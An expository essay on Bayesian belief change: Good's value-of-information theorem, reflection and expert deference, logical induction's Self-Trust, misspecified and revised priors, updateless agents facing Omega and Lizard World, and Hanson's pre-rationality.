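Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out several assumptions it needs. Making the observation must not alter what the agent is observing, as happens in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will condition on what it observes and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows,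 so the prisoner has no reason to welcome the experiment.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the relevant states do not depend on which act the agent chooses. Evidential decision theory drops this assumption, and Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that an agent who follows it may decline free information. The agent can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that one, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000. Now suppose he may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, since that is then worth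 $1,000 more. He therefore expects only $101,000 if he looks, and so he chooses not to.

Other assumptions can be dropped. Someone who glimpses a sofa in a dim room may become more confident that it is green without learning any proposition for certain. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases, and Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extends Good's result to agents who follow it. Skyrms dropped every assumption about how beliefs change. Suppose the farmer has the first walker's utilities. With credence r in rain, her best act is worth 5 or 10 × (1 − r), whichever is larger. That is 5 at her present credence of 0.5, 5 at 0.9 and 9 at 0.1. Since she expects to move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, she expects her best act after the change to be worth 7. The value of the best act is always a convex function of the agent's credences, so its average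 over the possible later credences is at least as high as its value at their average. For this to give the agent a reason to wait, Skyrms requires only that she regard the coming change as a legitimate way to learn.

### Reflection and the later selves one should not trust

The usual formal version of this condition is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires that

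P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r

The agent should have credence r in A on the supposition that it will later have credence r in A. Philosophers say that an agent who defers to a function in this way treats it as an expert, and they have proposed similar rules for objective chances and for people who know more. The agent's present credence must therefore equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities. The first walker, whose present credence is 0.6, meets this requirement. She gives herself a 0.6 chance of moving to about 0.83 and a 0.4 chance of moving to 0.25, and the weighted average is 0.6.

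Van Fraassen first defended reflection by arguing that a clever bookmaker could offer anyone who violated it a series of bets, each acceptable when offered, that together would guarantee a loss. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) replies that the argument relies on "dubious infallibility assumptions". Without them, an agent can violate reflection and avoid a sure loss if it obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditioning. An agent that updates by any other rule is exposed to a sure loss even without those assumptions, so the betting argument supports conditioning better than it supports reflection.

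Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, no longer relied on betting and instead described a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain in the evening and updates the figure overnight by following a manual. Suppose someone studies the manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20 per cent whatever data come in. By the forecaster's own procedures, his evening figure is then too high, and he could not ignore this and keep his professional integrity. Van Fraassen's general principle is that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she may come to have, as far as she can now tell.

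This is persuasive for someone following a sensible manual. But David Christensen, who criticised both the principle and the betting argument in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), pointed out that opinions can also change for bad reasons. Suppose a woman knows that she will take a drug tomorrow that will make her confident she can fly. Even on the assumption that she will be confident tomorrow, she should now be almost certain that she can't. The principle also fails in cases of ordinary forgetting. She is certain today that she had eggs for breakfast, but expects that in a year she will have only a modest credence that she ate them on this date. Her later opinion will rest on less evidence than she has now, so she should prefer her present credence and not lower it in anticipation.

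She may also expect to reason badly. *Don’t Stop Believing* describes a man with firm views on whether capital punishment deters crime who reads a study that counts against them. He then involuntarily forgets the study entirely and is as confident as before. If he knew he was prone to this, he would have to expect his later confidence to be too high. The same paper imagines a woman whose entire set of beliefs changes at random every minute, so that she says she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at every moment, so each set is best by its own standards, but she never has reason to trust the next one.

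Briggs showed in 2009 that reflection always holds under standard Bayesian updating, so the counterexamples all involve some departure from it. They refute the idea that a later opinion deserves trust because it is later or one's own, but they leave Good's theorem intact, because it assumes that the agent will condition on what it learns. The farmer trusts the forecaster because the forecaster tends to announce the higher figure when it is going to rain, whereas the woman who takes the drug will be just as confident that she can fly whether or not she can.

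### Which changes could have come from learning

An agent can't always say what it has learned, as with the sofa in the dim room, so it would help to have a test of whether a change of belief could have come from learning. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) develops one from earlier work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. The test is whether the change can be represented as conditioning on some proposition, possibly one the agent can't express.

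For a change from one probability function to another, over finitely many possibilities, Diaconis and Zabell's condition is very weak. It requires only that nothing goes from probability zero to a positive probability. The walker who adopts the second walker's table at noon passes easily, since she had given every combination of sky and weather some probability. The test becomes more demanding when it covers all the functions the agent might end up with. Huttegger proves that such a change can be represented as conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors:

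P = B₁P₁ + B₂P₂ + … + BₙPₙ

where the weights B₁ to Bₙ are not negative and add up to 1.

An average is enough because we can model the agent as opening a sealed envelope that specifies the function it will adopt. Envelope i has probability Bᵢ, and given envelope i, the states of the world have the probabilities that Pᵢ assigns them. Conditioning on the envelope's contents then gives the agent exactly the specified function. Before the agent opens the envelope, its probabilities are the average of all these functions, which is the prior it started with. The converse holds because conditioning on one of several exclusive and exhaustive propositions always produces posteriors that average to the prior.

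The test rules out any change whose result the agent can predict exactly. If the walker knows in the morning that she will adopt the second table at noon, then that table is her only possible posterior, and it differs from her prior. The woman who is certain to take the drug fails the test for the same reason. The woman who will forget her breakfast fails even the weaker test, because she will give positive probability to something she now rules out. Huttegger concludes that when a change cannot be represented as conditioning, this indicates, at least to a first approximation, that no learning supports it.

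But a change can pass the test without deserving any trust. Suppose the farmer tosses a coin and adopts a credence of 0.9 in rain on heads and 0.1 on tails. Her possible credences average 0.5, as they should, but the coin has nothing to do with the weather and she expects a loss of 0.41. A forecaster who mixed up his two announcements, giving 0.1 on days that call for 0.9 and 0.9 on days that call for 0.1, would be worse. His announcements also average 0.5, but adopting them would have an expected loss of 0.73. The farmer could still learn from him if she knew about the mix-up, since on hearing 0.1 she could condition and arrive at 0.9. So Huttegger's condition is necessary for learning, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to adopt another function's verdicts, because that depends on how those verdicts are related to the facts.

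### Letting someone else make every decision

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that deferring to someone's opinions means preferring, for every decision, to use them instead of one's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert chooses using their own probabilities but the agent's utilities. The agent must decide whether to hand over the choice before learning what the expert thinks.

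Dorst and colleagues wanted a condition weaker than reflection because reflection rules out deferring to experts who may be unsure that their own credences are the expert ones. Suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.5 in rain and knows that the expert credence will be 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. On learning that it was 0.9, she would become certain of rain, so she violates reflection. But the expert credence is closer to the truth than hers in both cases, so she would do well to let it guide her decisions. An expert can be unsure in this way when the "expert" is whatever credence the evidence supports, and the evidence is too ambiguous to settle what that is. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest.

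Under a popular repair, the agent adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that its own opinions were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. If the expert's credence in rain were 0.2 whenever it was going to rain and 0.8 whenever it wasn't, the farmer could satisfy the rule and still know that the expert would lose every even-money bet on rain.

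Their own condition, which they call Total Trust, concerns estimates of quantities. Let π be the agent's probability function, and let P be the expert's, whatever it is. The agent totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_π(X, given that E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

An agent totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity and any number t, the agent's estimate of the quantity is at least t on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least t. This condition applies only when the agent gives the supposition a positive probability. Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if, in every decision problem with finitely many options, it expects to do at least as well by following the expert's recommendations as by choosing any one option itself.

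One half of the proof shows that if the condition fails, the agent would sometimes rather choose for itself. Suppose that for some gamble X, the agent would expect less than t from X on learning that the expert's estimate was at least t. Suppose also that the choice is between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. If the sum is close enough to t, the expert will choose X in exactly those cases where its estimate is at least t, and in those cases the agent expects X to yield less than the sum. The agent would therefore rather take the sum than let the expert choose. The other half shows that whenever an agent would rather choose for itself, the condition fails for some gamble.

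Trusting the expert about every yes-or-no question is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states, to which the agent assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The agent trusts the expert on each proposition, in the sense that if it learned that the expert's credence in the proposition was at least t, its own credence would be at least t too. This holds even for conditional credences. But the bet has a positive expected value under all three probability functions the expert might have, so the expert is certain to accept it, while the agent expects to lose 0.26.

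Expecting an expert to have a lower squared error isn't enough either to justify deferring to him in every decision. Consider a weather version of one of Dorst and colleagues' examples. On half of all days a forecaster announces 0.9, and it rains on 80 per cent of them. On the other half he announces 0.4, and it never rains. The farmer's own credence is 0.4, which gives her an expected squared error of 0.24, while the forecaster's is only 0.165. But if someone offers a bet that costs 0.85 and pays 1 if it rains, the forecaster will buy it whenever he announces 0.9, and lose 0.05 on average. The farmer would have declined. She could defer to the first forecaster because his announcements were calibrated.

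Dorst and colleagues find that an agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if it expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than its own by every strictly proper measure of accuracy, unless it is certain that the two estimates are the same. If only one such measure were legitimate, as some philosophers hold of squared error, this equivalence would not hold. They take this as some support for allowing many measures.

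They also describe what the expert's possible opinions must be like. The agent's function has to be an average of them, much as in Huttegger's theorem. Each possible opinion must also be an average of the opinion the expert would have on learning that this function was the expert one, and the other expert opinions that the function leaves open. Suppose the expert credence in rain is 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. Learning that the expert credence is 0.9 then means learning that it will rain, which raises the credence to 1. Since 0.9 lies between 1 and 0.2, it meets the requirement. If the expert credence is instead 0.2 when it is going to rain and 0.8 when it isn't, 0.2 would have to lie between 1 and 0.8, and it doesn't. This second requirement excludes experts whose opinions run against the facts, which the requirement on the agent's function doesn't do by itself.

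Most trust covers only some subjects, and in such cases reflection can fail even if the expert has no self-doubt. *Local Trust* describes Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something, but whom it is still better to let decide. An example from Dorst and colleagues shows how this is possible. A forecaster is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of dry weather on another quarter, and on those days he is always right. On the remaining half he gives rain a probability of 0.6, but it rains on only 50 per cent of them. Suppose a bet on rain costs 0.55 and pays 1. A farmer with a credence of 0.5 in rain would decline it and gain nothing. The forecaster would buy it on three days out of four, losing a little on average when he announces 0.6 and gaining more when he is certain of rain, for an average gain of about 0.09 a day. So the farmer should let him choose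 if she has to settle the matter before the forecast. If she can hear the forecast first, she should condition on it and buy only when he is certain of rain, for an average gain of about 0.11 a day.

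## Changing one's prior by thinking

The argument for keeping one's own prior assumes that the agent can compute everything the prior implies and has left out no hypothesis that matters. Real agents meet neither condition. Suppose a woman wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. She knows that about 22 per cent of odd numbers of that size are prime, so her credence is 0.22, and by squared error she expects a loss of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. She also has a program that tries every possible divisor and reports 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it isn't. She expects no loss at all from adopting whatever the program reports, so she prefers its verdict to her own. (It reports 0, because 8,633 is 89 × 97.)

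This is a small version of Demski's factoring example. The farmer's forecaster may have had evidence the farmer lacked, but the program's answer follows from rules of arithmetic the woman already accepts. With enough patience, she could work it out in her head.

The laws of probability rule out her kind of uncertainty. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, a coherent prior that includes arithmetic gives "8,633 is prime" a probability of zero from the start. The woman starts at 0.22, so her move to zero can't come from conditioning such a prior, and is instead what Demski calls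 a non-Bayesian update.

To condition on the program's output as she would on a thermometer reading, the woman would need to give both possible outputs some probability, but a coherent prior that includes arithmetic and the program's code gives one of them probability 1. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* objected that a factoring algorithm is a flowchart ending in "yes" or "no", not a probability distribution. Demski accepted that the post should have distinguished distributions from descriptions of distributions, but maintained that an agent can prefer to run a program and use the output in place of its own beliefs. The woman's preference depends on that distinction because, until the program finishes, she has only a description of the better function.

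Demski uses this case to argue against strict empiricists, who think that knowledge comes only from observing the world. They can admit that other people have better probabilities, but they deny that anyone could catch up with those people just by thinking. Demski sees no way to justify this denial unless the agent has unlimited computing power.

### Trusting beliefs that one has not yet worked out

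The woman knows that her program is correct, but more often an agent expects further thought to help without having proof that it will. Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of how a reasoner's credences in mathematical statements should change as it thinks. The theory also covers the reasoner's beliefs about its own later beliefs.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices. Each statement in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a credence of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell shares at those prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with what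 the theorem prover has found so far. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it using a strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

This standard relaxes an older one, which an agent failed if anyone could make a Dutch book against it (offer it bets that together guarantee a loss). A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't know can always make one, so only a logically omniscient agent could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet their weaker standard. It simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders can gain almost nothing.

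A logical inductor learns to recognise patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent. It can also learn to rely on a source of conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims to start trusting the ones he could not yet verify.

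Its beliefs about its own future are similar to those of an agent that expects to condition. Its credence in a statement today is approximately the credence it expects, on average, to have on a given later day. A shorter paper by the same researchers, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains why this does not yet amount to trust. A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 might expect to discover the truth and then "react insanely", becoming certain of the opposite. Its expected later credence would still be 0.5, as with the forecaster who mixed up his two announcements.

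A further theorem, called Self-Trust, rules this out. Roughly, it states that

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) ≥ p

with an error that shrinks to zero over time. If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of a statement, its credence on that supposition is at least 0.95, even if it now considers the statement unlikely.

The rough version fails for statements that refer to the reasoner's own credences. Let A be the statement "On that later day, the reasoner will give A a probability below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, A is false, so on that supposition the reasoner should now give A a probability of 0. The exact theorem avoids this problem because the present reasoner gets slightly blurred rather than exact information about the later credence. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better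 than them on paradoxical statements like A.

Self-Trust has the same form as Total Trust, the condition under which an agent would let an expert make all its decisions. The longer paper also proves a version of Self-Trust for estimates of quantities, which Total Trust requires. The proof that Total Trust justifies deference assumes coherent probabilities, but a logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit, so the justification holds only approximately at best. With that reservation, the theorem gives a formal sense in which an agent can prefer the beliefs it will reach by thinking longer, without knowing what they will be.

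Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and that their algorithm is inefficient and does not choose which questions to work on. Someone who sleeps on a question also has no guarantee that her mind meets the criterion. The theorem shows that a limited reasoner can consistently trust its second thoughts, but a particular reasoner needs some other reason to believe that its second thoughts are any good.

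Radical probabilism, a view that comes from Richard Jeffrey, lets an agent change its credences without conditioning on anything. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* doubted that much of substance would be left of it without logical induction. A Dutch book is a fair test of an agent only if the bookmaker knows nothing the agent could not have known, and radical probabilism without logical induction simply assumes some account of what the agent could have known. The commenter added that Demski's proofs that a radical probabilist's beliefs converge and become calibrated seemed to need logical induction too.

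Demski replied that logical induction supplies the missing account by specifying which bookmakers count. Demski also denied that the talk of Dutch books was incidental, because the criterion came first, the algorithm followed soon after, and the algorithm's virtues would be a disorganised list without the criterion. But Demski agreed with the commenter that getting the benefits had taken more than dropping assumptions. It remained unclear whether a logical inductor, which can have beliefs about the program running it, knows that the program is its own. If it doesn't, Self-Trust describes confidence in a reliable program more than in oneself.

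The commenter's point seems right. Without the rule that one may change one's beliefs only by conditioning, the woman can adopt the program's verdict, but she could equally adopt the result of a coin toss. Her reason to prefer the program is that it is correct.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

An agent can also lack the right hypothesis, even with unlimited computing power. In Demski's example, a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads one third or two thirds of the time.

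Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin, and each tail halves them. If the agent starts at even odds, the odds after any run of flips are 2 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. For a fair coin, that difference wanders ever more widely but keeps returning to zero. The table shows one ordinary run of flips. The last column shows what happens if the agent also considers a fair coin and starts with a third of its credence on each of the three hypotheses.

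| Flips | Heads | Credence in the heads-biased coin (two hypotheses) | Credence that the next flip is heads (two hypotheses) | Credence in the fair coin (three hypotheses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 53 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 96 | 0.004 | 0.33 | 0.9999 |

With two hypotheses, the agent is almost certain of one bias after 100 flips and almost certain of the other after 200. Its expected squared error on the next flip is then about 0.28. If it had ignored the evidence and kept its credence evenly split, it would have kept predicting heads with probability 0.5, for an expected error of 0.25. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair is better still, because it gives the same predictions in the long run and would also let the agent learn that the coin was biased if it were.

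The agent cannot work any of this out from the two-hypothesis prior. Under that prior, the coin certainly has one of the two biases, and conditioning will soon identify which and reduce the expected error to 0.22, whereas refusing to learn would leave it at 0.25. The agent can prefer the even split only if it suspects that neither hypothesis is true. The flips give it reason to suspect this, since a coin with either bias would produce between 96 and 104 heads in 200 flips only about once in 80,000 attempts. But if its prior contains only the two biases, conditioning on the flips cannot lower its credence in both.

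Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show more generally that when an agent's models are all wrong, some non-Bayesian ways of updating can outperform Bayesian ones. Crude repairs can also help. Demski imagines an observer of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 who gives each new digit a one-third chance of being a 1. She may never think of the alternating pattern, which would let her predict perfectly, but she can see that 1s come up half the time and raise her estimate to one half, which reduces her average squared error from 0.28 to 0.25. In a harder case, correcting one's calibration this way might be much easier than inventing the right hypothesis.

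An agent could try to avoid the problem by starting with a prior that includes every hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior, the best-known attempt, gives some probability to every sequence of observations that a computer program could generate. No computer can calculate it exactly, and Demski points out that nothing guarantees that the universe is computable. Very broad priors also create a difficulty for updateless agents.

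### Hypotheses the agent had not thought of

Economists have studied how an agent's credences should change when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The main proposal is reverse Bayesianism, from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*. It requires that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities:

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives the example of someone drawing from an urn that she knows contains red and blue balls. She gives probability 1/2 to drawing red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some colour not yet seen. She then draws a green ball. Under reverse Bayesianism, red remains twice as probable as blue, and she can divide the 1/4 she had given to unseen colours between green and any colours still unseen.

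The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Suppose the agent thinks of the fair coin only after 200 flips, when it favours the tails-biased coin by 256 to 1. It could give the fair coin one per cent of its present credence and shrink the rest in proportion. Or it could give the fair coin one per cent in its original prior and condition on all 200 flips again, which would bring its credence in a fair coin to 0.994. Both procedures preserve the ratio of 256 to 1. Only the second uses the flips as evidence about the fair coin, and it does so by replacing the prior.

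Sometimes even the ratios ought to change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. A detective might think the cook twice as likely as the guest to have committed a theft, because the guest could not have left his room unseen. If it then occurs to her that old houses like this one often have back staircases, she should suspect the guest more, even though she has not found a staircase.

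Schipper asks, more broadly, why anyone should keep the old ratios after learning that they came from a defective list of possibilities. In an experiment that Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann ran with two colleagues, participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when an unforeseen change left elements of the old world in place. This is evidence about how people respond to modest surprises, but it doesn't settle how they should respond to an idea that undermines their whole picture.

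An agent can also take into account that it may have missed something. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who give some probability to discovering consequences they cannot yet imagine, and attach a utility to them. This gives the agent a reason to welcome new ideas before it has them. It helps less with prediction, because "some hypothesis I haven't thought of" implies no particular chance of heads.

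Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, allows an agent to abandon its prior. The agent has a "prior over priors" and works with one of those priors at a time. If it learns something that its current prior gave a probability above some threshold, it conditions as usual. Otherwise, it updates the prior over priors and adopts the prior that is then most likely. With a threshold of one in a thousand, an agent who learned that 200 flips had produced between 96 and 104 heads would drop the two-bias prior, and could switch to one that included a fair coin if it had one among its other priors.

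The coin example also shows two weaknesses of the model. The agent can switch only to a prior it already had available, so the model doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from. Whether the threshold is met also depends on how the agent describes what it saw. Every exact sequence of 200 flips is extremely improbable under every hypothesis, so an agent that treated the whole sequence as a single observation would reject any prior it had.

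Schipper's extension covers new ideas as well as surprising events. When the agent becomes aware of a new distinction, each of its priors splits into more detailed versions, which share its weight. The agent then adopts the most probable version. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a prior on which some proposition is 50 per cent likely, and 0.1 to a second prior on which it is two-thirds likely. If the first prior splits into ten equally weighted versions and the second has only one, each version of the first gets 0.09, so the agent adopts the second, which still has 0.1. Schipper takes this to show that an agent with the slightest doubt about its prior may appear to violate reverse Bayesianism. But the agent switches only because it must adopt a single prior. If it averaged over all the versions, its credence in the proposition would be about 0.52 both before and after.

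An agent that drops its prior can be open to a Dutch book. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the Dutch books against an agent are small if it almost always conditions and only rarely replaces a failed model. An agent might reasonably accept that small risk to avoid being stuck with the two biased coins forever.

### Whether to change a prior after seeing the data

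Statisticians face this question whenever an analysis gives a result they find hard to believe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo collected their answers in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* The strictest comes from the statistician Stephen Senn, who holds that no set of results should make a Bayesian wish to change her prior. If some result would, then her prior was wrong even for the results that would have left her content with it.

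I. J. Good proposed imagining every possible result in advance and choosing a prior one would accept whichever occurred. He conceded that in practice one might still have to change it afterwards. Dennis Lindley, a subjective Bayesian, said that he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable conclusion. David Cox saw nothing inconsistent in this, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible after seeing them.

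Andrew Gelman replied to Mayo that the prior deserves no special treatment. A statistical model is a placeholder, and if its conclusions don't make sense, the analyst must have left out information she has. She should improve the model and rerun the analysis, whether the fault lies in the prior or in the assumptions about how the data arose.

Senn answered in the same discussion that a prior works like data one already has, and that no statistical procedure lets people change their data. His more practical objection was that an analyst who looks for problems with her model and finds none reports her conclusion too confidently, as if she would have kept the model whatever she found.

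This effect can be large, as the coin example shows. Suppose an analyst starts with the two biased coins but intends to add a fair one if the share of heads is close to half. She sees seven heads in ten flips, keeps her model, and reports a credence of 0.94 in the heads-biased coin. If she had given the fair coin a third of her credence from the start, she would have reported 0.66. She was willing to add the fair coin, so she took it seriously all along, but she gave it no weight in her report.

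Senn's standard is sound for an agent that could list every hypothesis in advance. For anyone else, his argument shows less than it may seem to, because it doesn't rule out a rational person coming to think her prior mistaken. He claims only that she has then stepped outside Bayesian inference and can't present the result as if she had stayed within it. Ortoleva (2024), in *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating*, likewise distinguishes people who question their initial prior from people who depart from Bayes' rule through bias or error. An analyst can reduce the danger Cox describes by using some of her data to choose a model and the rest to test it, but an agent that has only one history to learn from may have no data to set aside for the test.

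### Revising the prior of an updateless agent

A mistaken prior does more lasting damage to an agent that follows updateless decision theory than to one that conditions on its observations. An agent that conditions stops acting on hypotheses that its observations rule out, but an updateless agent keeps choosing the policy that its original prior ranks highest, so those hypotheses can influence it forever.

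Demski illustrates this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega returns every week and asks for $100 because of the same coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would give up the $100. Under the original prior, each week's payment is as good a deal as the first, so the updateless agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. Many people who would pay once begin to feel foolish by the hundredth week. The feeling may be stronger if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because then the world in which the agent would have collected is logically impossible.

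Demski's more persuasive case is Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gives equal probability to being on Earth and to being in a world where lizards reward the kind of agent that conditions on what it sees. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers the original bet, in which a policy of paying was worth $45. The lizards give $60 to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. By the original prior, paying is worth half of $45, or $22.50, and refusing is worth half of $60, or $30. The agent therefore refuses, even though it knows it is on Earth and will never meet the lizards. If the prior gave Lizard World a probability of only one per cent, the agent would still refuse if the lizards' reward were more than $4,455.

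Critics of the example replied that agents of every kind can have bizarre priors. An agent who conditions on evidence might still avoid apples all her life because she thinks a god will reward her for it after death. Demski accepted this but thought updateless agents are worse off, since the lizards still influence their choices after they observe that they are on Earth. Another critic suggested that for every world that rewards refusing, there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Demski expects that, unless someone designs a broad prior to prevent it, the agent's choices will often depend more on imaginary alternatives than on what it knows about its own situation.

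This creates a problem for the updateless agent, which needs a broad prior to have any chance of including the truth, because a broad prior also gives weight to Lizard World. Open-minded updatelessness is a proposed solution. The agent stays updateless about ordinary observations, such as how Omega's coin landed, but can revise the prior itself. Its proponents originally intended the agent to do this when it became aware of new possibilities or reflected on how one ought to set priors. An agent that decided on reflection that Lizard World had never deserved serious credence could therefore drop it and still pay Omega. Demski also considers a different rule, under which the agent conditions on every observation after some delay, so it would pay Omega for a while and then stop.

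The obvious objection is that an updateless agent already has a good reason, by its own prior, for everything it does, and can't criticize that prior from any other standpoint. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is good only if the prior is good. Decision theorists tend to forget this because they set up problems by stipulating that the prior is correct.

Demski uses a thought experiment to show that people do not treat the prior as beyond question. Suppose we are building an AI to act updatelessly on our behalf. It seems that we should give it our own prior, but suppose we have narrowed that down to two candidates and can't tell which is ours, though the AI could find out. Suppose also that acting on a fifty-fifty mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the first. We would surely want the AI to find out which candidate is ours and act on that one alone. The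 same reasoning applies to us, since we are also still working out what our own prior should be.

One reader thought an ordinary updateless agent could handle the case, because "find out which candidate is right, then act on it" is itself a policy, and it may well score highest under the mixture. Demski agreed that this works when each candidate concerns only the world in which it is correct, and gave an example about values where that condition fails. An AI thinks it equally likely that rainbows matter or that puppies do, and will find out which before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. In the second column below, each candidate also gives equal weight to what the AI would have done had the other been correct.

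| Policy | Each candidate cares about its own world | Each candidate cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

In the second column, the AI does best by making rainbows no matter what it learns. Demski argues that candidate priors can interfere with one another in the same way, as Lizard World interferes with Earth, and that such candidates are hard to exclude from a broad prior in advance.

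The most serious objection to open-mindedness is that no general rule separates safe revisions from unsafe ones. Omega punishes agents for conditioning on a coin flip, and some other being could also punish them for reconsidering which priors they endorse. A critic of Demski's proposal concluded that an agent must either revise its prior and give up what it could have gained by keeping it, or never revise it and risk being stuck with its first mistakes forever. On this view, theorists should study which traps the actual world is likely to contain instead of looking for a general solution.

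Demski is willing to assume such traps away to get clean theorems, provided the resulting theory still works tolerably well when they occur. Demski also hopes for a compromise in which the agent pays Omega some of the time. One way to get this is to treat the two outcomes of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times, and the agent wants to maximise the product of what it ends up with in the two cases. Paying twice leaves it with $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other. Paying three times leaves $200 and $30,500, which gives a slightly smaller product, so the agent should pay twice. An agent maximising expected money would pay all five times.

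The critic was not persuaded, because even when the losses are spread over several offers, the agent must still choose each time Omega asks whether to act on the prior it started with or on one it has come to prefer. It cannot know beforehand that changing its prior won't leave it worse off.

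## What the origin of a prior says about its quality

Suppose a man firmly believes that fleas sing, then learns that the belief came from an experimenter who altered people's brains to give them odd convictions. He has learned nothing about fleas, and his prior is still best when judged by its own probabilities. Yet it would seem irrational for him to keep believing that fleas sing. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, takes this example from William Talbott and asks what a rational agent can believe about where its prior came from.

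### Pre-priors and pre-rationality

The standard model of a group of Bayesian agents can't represent such beliefs. It consists of a set of possible states of the world, a prior for each agent, and an account of what each agent learns in each state. Each agent's prior is the same in every state, so every agent is certain of its own prior and everyone else's. An agent can't consider how likely it was to get a different prior, because there is no state in which it has one.

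Hanson therefore embeds the standard model in a larger one, whose states specify both how the world is and which prior each agent has. A pre-prior is a probability function over these larger states. It represents what the agent would think reasonable to believe before finding out which priors anyone had received, including what it thinks about the genetic or cultural processes that hand them out. If agent i has pre-prior qᵢ and prior pᵢ, Hanson's condition is that for every event E,

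qᵢ(E, given that the agents' priors are p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

The equation requires an agent's prior to equal its pre-prior updated on which priors everyone received. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. It applies to the priors an agent might have had as well as the one it has. Hanson also allows both sides of the equation to be conditional on background information, since people learn about genetics only after they have begun to form beliefs.

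Only the agent's own prior appears on the right-hand side, so once a pre-rational agent takes its own prior into account, other people's priors give it no further information about any event. The agent must think that its prior would have given an event a higher probability only if the event had been more likely, and that other people's priors correlate with the truth only to the extent that they correlate with its own. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums this up as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

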